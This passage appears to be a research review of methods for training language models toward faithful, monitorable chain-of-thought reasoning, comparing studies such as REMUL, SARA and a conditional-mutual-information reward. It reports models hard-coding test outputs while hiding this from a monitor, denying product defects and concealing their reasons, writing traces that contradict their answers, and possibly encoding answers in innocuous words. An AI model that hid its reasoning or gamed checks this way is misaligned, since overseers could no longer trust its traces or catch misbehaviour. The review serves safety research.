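In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested REMUL, the only one of these methods whose reward can work entirely without labels. The model being trained, called the speaker, answers a question. A program cuts the speaker's reasoning trace to 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gives each shortened trace, with the question, to three other models, called listeners. Each listener continues the reasoning and gives an answer. The reward is how many of these nine answers match the speaker's.

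On the pencil question, this reward would penalise the response that calculates 12 and then answers 15, because most listeners that continued from "4 × 3 = 12" would presumably answer 12. If the listeners also overlooked the free pack, a speaker that consistently answered 12 would get the full reward. If they could easily solve the question on their own, an answer of 15 would match theirs almost regardless of the trace. The reward therefore partly measures agreement with other models, as well as whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

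The speakers were Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which also has 14 billion parameters. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained them on 1,250 questions from five reasoning tasks, then tested them on four other benchmarks of logic, deduction and similar problems. They used three faithfulness measures, none of which was the listener reward:

- Hint usage is the share of changed answers for which the trace mentions a hint that the experimenters added to the question.
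- The early-answer score is higher if the model needs more of its trace to answer correctly.
- The planted-mistake score is higher if errors inserted into the trace make the model's answers less accurate.

The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for Qwen3-14B:

| Training | Labels | Accuracy | Hint usage | Early-answer score | Planted-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
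| Listener reward only | No | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Correct answers only | Yes | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Both rewards added together | Yes | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Full REMUL | Yes | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Hint usage only | Yes | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The label-free listener reward improved all three measures but lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Phi-4 showed the same trade-off, as hint usage rose by 3.7 points and accuracy fell by 2.2. Rewarding correct answers alone raised accuracy but worsened the faithfulness measures.

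Qwen3-14B trained on the sum of the two rewards scored below the untrained model on both accuracy and hint usage. During training, the listener reward rose slowly while the correctness reward stagnated. The rewards' relative weights may be partly responsible, since the published formulas let the listeners contribute up to 9 points and a correct answer only 3. Yu and colleagues gave a correct answer at least as much weight as their added measure, and their model's accuracy held up.

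Full REMUL trains for faithfulness and accuracy in separate stages. The model first trains with the listener reward. It then learns from labels to produce the correct answer tokens, and the text of the trace is excluded from this update. This method kept most of the gain in faithfulness and raised accuracy above its starting level.

### How strong is the label-free result?

The early-answer and planted-mistake scores depend on accuracy, but the last row of the table is evidence against lower accuracy alone raising them. The model trained only to mention hints lost the most accuracy, and both its scores fell. Full REMUL raised accuracy and both scores.

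The hint result is less secure because it is a percentage of the answers that changed, and the number of changed answers can vary. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, one of the four benchmarks, hint usage rose from 56.7% (34 of 60 changed answers) before training to 61.8% (34 of 55) after it. The number of traces that mentioned the hint stayed at 34, while the number of unacknowledged changes fell from 26 to 21. Across all four benchmarks, hint usage rose from about 67% to 71% of roughly 1,550 changed answers, an increase of a little more than two standard errors. Sivakumaran and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the increase another run would reproduce.

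A program detected mentions of the hint by looking for phrases such as "hint", "you think" and "I agree". A trace could include one of these without giving the real reason for the change. The hints always suggested the correct answer, so the test did not cover misleading ones. In a related check, full REMUL slightly increased how often the model switched to the user's suggestion, from 38.6% before training to 41.8%. A more deferential model may also mention the user's opinion more often.

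REMUL's effect depended heavily on the choice of listeners. When three copies of the speaker's own model replaced the mixed group, hint usage rose by less than one point on the two benchmarks tested, compared with nearly three points for full REMUL. A single randomly chosen listener did little better on one benchmark and slightly worse than no training on the other. This matters for designs in which a model reads its own trace, because a reader similar to the writer can fill in missing steps the same way, leaving the gaps undetected.

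### An entailment score measures something else

*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) reports a much larger difference. It compares GRPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the questions were school maths problems from GSM8K. The GRPO reward combined correct answers, the required format and a check on the numbers, with no separate term for faithfulness.

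The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.491 on what the paper calls faithfulness when trained with GRPO, 56% higher than the 0.314 it scored with DPO. Accuracy was almost the same, at 75.5% with GRPO and 74.0% with DPO, a difference of three questions out of 200.

A language model trained to judge entailment produces the score by estimating whether the tested model's trace implies the reference explanation for the question. On the pencil question, a trace that counts five packs and multiplies by three would probably score well. It would get the same score whether the model had used those steps or had recalled the answer, 15, and written the steps afterwards. If the model answered 12, an accurate account of how it got there would score badly because it would contradict the reference. Jacovi and Goldberg advised keeping correct labels out of faithfulness tests to prevent this problem.

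The score does not seem to track reasoning quality either. GRPO scored 0.476 with the smallest model, which answered 25% of questions correctly, and 0.491 with the largest. DPO's score stayed at about 0.31 while its accuracy rose from 31.5% to 74.0%. If the score measured sound reasoning, it should have risen much more. It may mostly reflect how closely a trace resembles the reference's style.

Mohammadi and colleagues also don't report scores for the models before training. Even a perfect measure of faithfulness could therefore show only that GRPO produced more faithful traces than DPO, not that GRPO made the original models more faithful.

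*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses "faithfulness" in yet another sense. It rewards individual reasoning steps to reduce what it calls faithfulness hallucinations, mainly in tasks where a model answers questions from supplied documents. It reports that outcome rewards make this problem worse, even in traces that lead to correct answers.

### Changing the update or filtering the reward

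A designer can also try to make the model use its trace without rewarding any property of the trace's text. Jia and colleagues kept an ordinary reward for correct answers or passed tests but changed how they calculated the update to the model's parameters. In one version, the answer tokens cannot draw directly on the question during the update, so anything the model learns about answering has to come through the trace. In another, only the trace's tokens contribute to the update. A third disturbs the model's internal representation of the question and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

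Jia and colleagues tested their methods on arithmetic with hints, code repair and competition maths, using models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In the code task, a model can cheat by storing the expected outputs of the visible tests while its trace describes a real search for the bug. They report that their methods made such shortcuts more visible in the trace. In some settings, the trained models were also less likely to follow wrong hints. The methods need no judge or listener, but they need something to reward, so they do not replace labels.

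*Drop the Act* (2026) addresses reasoning that continues after the model has settled on its answer. A probe that stays fixed during training detects when the model has committed and filters the reward accordingly. Such reasoning fell by 11% to 100% across four kinds of task. Rewarding brevity instead produced more such reasoning on a programming benchmark, so shorter traces are not automatically more faithful. The paper distinguishes this timing problem from whether the written reasoning implies the answer, which a consistency reward checks.

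### Why the results differ

The five main studies differ in ways that affect how much their results can show:

| Study | Largest model trained by reinforcement learning | Faithfulness measure separate from the reward | Controls for content | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 7 billion | Partly | No | Three extra for CIR, none for SR |
| Mendi and Bent | 8 billion | Yes | Yes, with filler | Three for each reward |
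| Zhao and colleagues | 7 billion | No | No | Number not given |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | 14 billion | Yes | Partly, with planted mistakes | None reported |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 14 billion | No faithfulness reward | No | None reported |

Training directly on a measure nearly always raises it, so the improvement is weak evidence about anything else. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained one model to mention hints, and its hint usage rose by more than 12 points, the largest gain in the study. However, its other two faithfulness scores fell below those of the untrained model. If they had measured only hint usage, this model would have appeared the most faithful.

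Yu and colleagues partly address this problem, because rewarding CIR also raised SR, and rewarding SR also raised CIR. However, both measures were strongly correlated with length across the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces, at 0.70 for CIR and 0.59 for SR, so a reward that simply led the model to write out more of its working could have raised both. Longer working may well be more useful to a reader, but its length does not show that the model relied on it.

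CIR also doesn't control for the trace's content. Like the bonus in the *Why2Speak* experiment, it depends on what happens when the trace is missing, so a model that needed some text before answering but ignored its content could have a high CIR. Replacing the trace with filler would reveal this. The planted-mistake test that Sivakumaran and colleagues used partly avoids the problem, because it keeps a full span of reasoning and changes only the content. Their gain on that test is therefore harder to attribute to the model just needing a trace.

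The starting model also matters. On many of Yu and colleagues' tasks, a small model barely used its trace, so there was much room for improvement from rewarding its use. Mendi and Bent started with a larger model that already seemed to reach its answer during its reasoning. Model size had no simple effect. In the comparison of GRPO and DPO, the three-billion-parameter models did much worse than the smallest ones, probably because the same training settings did not suit every size. None of the five studies applied reinforcement learning to a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the far larger models that leading companies deploy.

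Chance differences between runs may account for some of the disagreement. Mendi and Bent found that the same reward could have a positive or negative effect depending on the random choices made during training. Zhao and colleagues found that results sometimes differed more between runs than between training datasets. Testing a single trained model on thousands of questions measures that model precisely, but it does not show what the same reward would do in another training run.

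### The missing label-free test

The listener-only version of REMUL is the only one of these experiments that trained without labels and then tested faithfulness with separate measures. Its results are encouraging but modest, and accuracy fell. The experiment also doesn't isolate answer-path consistency, because the listeners see the question and finish solving it themselves, so their verdict depends partly on their own ability.

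None of the studies rewarded a model only for matching its answer to the conclusion of its own trace and then measured faithfulness independently. One version of the cell-counting experiment rewarded agreement alone, but the experiment measured agreement and accuracy, not faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues did not test the faithfulness of models trained with CoVo. ACRE, which shuffles the answer options and has the model answer again, kept the correct label in its reward.

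The strictest form of such a reward will probably do little for faithfulness, because it depends only on the text. Faithfulness could improve only as a side effect, for example if the easiest way for the model to avoid contradicting its trace were to start following it. The model could earn the same reward by choosing an answer early and writing a trace to fit.

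## Rewarding the text that overseers read

Developers also read reasoning traces for safety. In tests, models that were about to cheat have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe how a separate program, called a monitor, can read the trace and flag anything suspicious so that the developer can block or review the response. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its trace. A reward for answer-path consistency puts training pressure on the text that the monitor reads.

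Monitoring depends on the trace matching what the model does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) collects published cases where it did not. On a competition problem, Claude Opus 4.5 derived the fraction 27903/32768 and then wrote that 27903 + 32768 = 237. The sum is wrong, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem, and Anthropic suspects that the model had memorised it. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 but answered 48, which was the rewarded answer. Anthropic often saw this behaviour when a training label was wrong.

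### Why training pressure may make traces less informative

Korbak and colleagues argue that traces are often informative because a model needs the trace as working memory on hard tasks and may write out its reasoning from habit on easier ones. An outcome reward does not depend on the content of the trace, so the model has little incentive to hide anything there.

That changes when a reward depends on the trace. Suppose a model passes programming tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, and its trace describes this plan. If a reward penalises traces that mention cheating, the model can improve its score by cheating less or by leaving the plan out of the trace. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding short, valid or inoffensive reasoning could make traces less faithful. Training answers to look good may also change the trace indirectly, because the same parameters produce both.

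By this definition, a consistency reward puts direct pressure on the trace, but the concern about concealment applies less strongly to it. A reward for good-looking reasoning would give a high score to an innocent trace followed by a hard-coded program. A consistency reward would give that response a low score, provided the judge noticed the mismatch, and would give a high score to a model that openly described its cheating.

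However, a visible contradiction is useful evidence for an overseer. In the Opus 4.6 case, it showed that something other than the calculation was producing 48. A consistency reward could lead the model either to answer 24 or to argue for 48. If a faulty label also rewarded 48, only arguing for 48 would earn both rewards, and the overseer would no longer see the contradiction that signaled a problem.

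Checking for agreement also doesn't reveal what a trace leaves out. Suppose an assistant chooses supplier B because of an instruction hidden in an email, but its trace gives B's low price as the reason. The trace and the choice agree, so the response would pass the check.

Korbak and colleagues accept that supervising models' reasoning might make them reason more safely, and that a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability. They call for research into which kinds of pressure do harm and how much is acceptable.

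### Rewarding traces that carry information

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train for monitorability directly. Their reward measures how much a trace reduces uncertainty about the model's output, beyond what the question already reveals. This quantity is called conditional mutual information. For a question x, the model writes n responses, each with a trace zᵢ and an output oᵢ:

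reward = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output and π is the model's probability for it. The formula compares the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces in the group, without using a label or a monitor.

In the pencil example, three of the eight responses answer 15. Suppose the sound trace and the lucky guess lead to 15, while the other six traces lead to 12, including the one in the contradictory response. Each trace gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer it leads to and 0.05 to the other. With one-token answers and natural logarithms, the rewards are:

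| Responses | Probability after own trace | Average over all traces | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with traces leading to 15 | 0.95 | 0.275 | +1.24 |
| Five that answer 12 | 0.95 | 0.725 | +0.27 |
| The contradictory one, answering 15 | 0.05 | 0.275 | −1.70 |

The contradictory response gets the lowest reward. The answer 15 gets a higher reward than 12 only because fewer traces lead to it, so 12 would get the higher reward if it were the rarer answer. The program caps rewards above the 75th percentile of each group to concentrate training on the least informative traces. This cap would bring +1.24 closer to +0.27.

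If the model had memorised 15 and gave it a probability of 0.95 after every trace, the reward would be zero, whereas CoVo would give its highest score. Comparing a trace with other complete traces also avoids a loophole in *Why2Speak*, where a model could earn a bonus by needing some text before its answer, whatever that text contained.

A trace can carry information that people cannot read. For example, a model could learn to begin its trace with "Okay" before one answer and "Right" before another. To discourage such codes, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model when its probability of giving a particular output after a particular trace differs from the original model's. The penalty does not rule out new codes.

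### Catching more cheating

One experiment started with a seven-billion-parameter model that earlier training had taught to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. Anwar and colleagues then trained it further with different rewards:

| Further training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating caught by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
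| Information reward with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Information reward without penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The full method made the model cheat less and made the remaining cheating easier to detect, although the monitor still missed more than 60% of it. Rewarding longer traces had a much smaller effect, so length does not explain the result.

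To find out what this training had changed, Anwar and colleagues gave the new traces to the model from before the training. It wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time with the new traces and 12.0% of the time with its own. Training had therefore mainly changed the model's traces, which strongly influenced the programs.

In another experiment, a 120-billion-parameter model had learned to deny product defects to customers and conceal its reasons. The information reward reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

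A model could also raise this reward by copying its answer into its trace. In the programming experiment, 34.7% of the traces contained copied text after training. When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copies, kept the programs the same and ran the monitor again, it caught 35.6% of the cheating, down from 37.4%. The improvement also held for traces that contained no copies. On science, maths and safety questions, the copy detector looked for the complete final response, so it would have missed partial copies and paraphrases.

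The results were more mixed for models whose traces had not been deliberately made worse. On three sets of harmful requests, the reward made a monitor better at predicting from a partial trace whether the response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. But cutting the traces short showed no increase in their influence on the outcome. Instead, there were fewer cases in which a partial trace contained a plan to comply and the answer did not carry it out, so a trace can become a better predictor of behaviour without having more influence on it.

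These findings show that rewarding a property of the trace does not always make the trace less informative. They do not contradict Korbak and colleagues, who left open which kinds of pressure do harm. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

### Changing the question to test the trace

Pres and colleagues argue for training models to be consistent across related questions. They propose adding a consistency score to the ordinary training objective:

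objective = ordinary objective + λ × average consistency

The weight λ determines how much consistency matters. To check a reasoning trace for consistency, a developer changes a factor that is decisive in the trace, then sees whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the model reaches 15 by counting the free pack in its trace, removing that pack from the question should change the answer to 12. A model that still answers 15 was probably not relying on the reasoning it wrote.

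This test can catch mismatches that comparing one trace with one answer would miss. In the supplier example, if the developer raised B's price and the assistant still chose B, price was not the real reason. The test needs no label, but passing it does not prove that a trace is faithful. The assistant might consider both the price and the hidden instruction but mention only the price. A model might also recall 15 for the familiar question and work out 12 for the new one.

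Pres and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly used such tests to evaluate traces, not to train models. They also cite experiments in which consistency training increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They recommend combining consistency training with a reward for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point.

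One objection is that someone still has to define consistency for each kind of question. Pres and colleagues reply that language models can do much of the judging, because it is easier to judge whether two responses are consistent than to produce consistent responses. This is plausible, but a model can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, as CLARity's experiments with smaller judges showed.

### Restricting the route from question to answer

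Jia and colleagues' methods change the update instead of the reward, so they don't score the trace. They restrict direct connections between the question and the answer only during training. When people use the model, its answer can still draw directly on the question.

In the arithmetic experiment, each question came with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. The modified updates made mentions much more common. But the program counted a mention whenever a trace contained the hint's value, so a trace that only stated its answer would count if that answer matched the hint.

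A stronger test changed the hint's value in either the question or the trace and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the change in the question increasingly outweighed the change in the trace. With three of the four modified updates, the change in the trace mattered about as much as the change in the question, or more.

In the code-repair experiment, the modified updates did not stop models from storing the expected outputs. Models still passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. But with three of the four updates, the shortcut appeared in the trace much more often. The exception was the update that blocked only the learning signal between the question and the answer and left the model's normal computation unchanged.

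Jia and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition maths without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model. The frequency of explicit acknowledgements of the hint stayed stable during the modified training but fell during ordinary training. This experiment used only the version in which the trace's tokens alone contribute to the update, because blocking connections was too computationally demanding at that scale.

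### Filtering responses with a fixed probe

ProFIL, proposed in *Drop the Act*, targets reasoning that continues after the model can already give the correct answer. It trains a probe to recognise this padding from the original model's activations. To label the training examples, a program stops the trace after each step and asks the model for an immediate answer. The first step after which the model answers correctly is the point of commitment, and every later step counts as padding. Once the probe is trained, it and the original model stay fixed.

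During reinforcement learning, the probe scores the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes each response. If the average score is too high, the response gets no reward and contributes nothing to the update. ProFIL needs labels to find the point of commitment and to calculate the ordinary reward.

The filter treats early answers very differently than CoVo does. If a model recalls 15 at the start of its response to the pencil question, the filter counts almost everything after that as padding. But like CIR, the filter cannot distinguish recall from a quick calculation.

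The frozen copy prevents the model from lowering its score by changing its own activations. But ProFIL still puts pressure on the text. The copy's activations depend on the text it reads, so the model could lower its score by changing its wording.

To check for evasion, the researchers repeated the immediate-answer test on responses to programming problems. The probe still separated padded responses from the others perfectly. GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's scores, rated 73% of ProFIL's programming traces as faithful, compared with 49% after ordinary training. A second judge compared responses in pairs and rated the ordinarily trained model's response as more padded in only 57% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

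Some of the reported reductions in padding are less impressive than they sound. The 100% reduction on school maths was a drop from three responses in 500 to none. In programming, the share of responses that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, but the final model solved four fewer test problems than the model given ordinary training (18.3% compared with 21.4%).

### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

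Agreement alone can be the wrong goal in safety training. A model may plan in its reasoning to help with a harmful request and then refuse in its answer. Rewarding only agreement between the two could make the model comply.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often only one of the reasoning trace and the answer was safe. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model produced such mismatches in 26% of its responses to one set of harmful requests. They also tested an attack that starts the model's trace with a plan to comply. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the attack cut the share of traces that recognised the harm and turned away from it, from 90.7% to 53.4%, but the share of safe answers fell only from 99.4% to 87.9%. As a result, mismatches rose from 2.6% to 33.2%.

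Their training method, SARA, rewards safety in both parts of a response to a harmful request:

reward = ½ × trace safety × early recognition + ½ × answer safety

Early recognition is 1 − k/N, where N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the number before the first one in which the model recognises the harm and turns away from it. Suppose that sentence is the third of ten, trace safety is 0.9 and answer safety is 1. The reward is then ½ × 0.9 × 0.8 + ½, or 0.86. If there is no such sentence, early recognition is zero, and the reward is only 0.5 even if the answer is perfectly safe.

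For harmless requests, the reward instead discourages unnecessary refusals. SARA needs no stored answers, but developers must mark each training request as harmful or harmless.

Unlike SARA, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate reward for agreement between the trace and the answer. A judge model scores whether the trace assesses the request's safety, whether the whole response is harmless, whether the trace and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. The reward is a weighted sum of these four scores. A harmful trace followed by a harmful answer could score well on agreement, but it would lose points for harmlessness.

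### Changed reasoning or changed wording?

Zhou and colleagues compared several rewards on the eight-billion-parameter model, using the same attack:

| Reward | Traces that recognise harm | Safe answers | Trace and answer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4% | 87.9% | 66.8% |
| Answer safety only | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| Trace safety only | 64.2% | 99.4% | 84.4% |
| Early recognition only | 71.6% | 93.3% | 81.5% |
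| SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |

Rewarding only the safety of the reasoning trace made the answers as safe as rewarding the answers directly did. Safer reasoning may have led to safer answers, but the update also reinforced refusals that followed safe traces, because it reinforces both the trace and the answer in every high-scoring response.

Other results suggest that some of the change may be in the wording. If SARA had improved the reasoning that determines the answer, models trained with it should resist new attacks better than models trained only on answer safety. Against an unfamiliar attack that targets the reasoning, the eight-billion-parameter models gave safe answers 52% of the time with SARA and 50% with the answer-only reward. The 14-billion-parameter models gave safe answers 56% of the time with either reward.

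SARA also rewards stock phrases, because one suitable sentence at the start of a trace earns full marks for early recognition. Sun and colleagues first train their model to imitate traces that assess the request, identify and justify the danger, refuse, and suggest something safer. A model could learn to reproduce that pattern without relying on it to reach its answer.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the trace evaluation with two judge models that had played no part in training. Under the attack, both judges found recognition of harm in more of SARA's traces than in those from the answer-only reward, by 15 and 18 percentage points. The improvement was therefore not limited to the judge used in training. But these judges also read only the text, so their ratings do not show whether the model used its reasoning.

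The models' activations could provide better evidence of whether SARA training changes their processing as well as their wording. Before training, the activations for harmful and harmless requests were much easier to tell apart just before the answer than just before the trace. Zhou and colleagues left out the trace when they measured activations before the answer, so the models could distinguish the requests without writing any reasoning. They did not repeat this analysis after SARA training. If the distinction appeared before the trace in the trained models, that would suggest their processing had changed too.

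Swapping traces would test their influence on the answers more directly, as it did in the programming experiment. Researchers could give SARA's traces to the original model, and the original model's unsafe traces to the SARA model, and check whether the answers changed to match. They could also replace the sentence that recognises the harm with filler of the same length. If the model still refused, its refusal would not depend on that sentence, although the model might have recognised the harm again when it answered.
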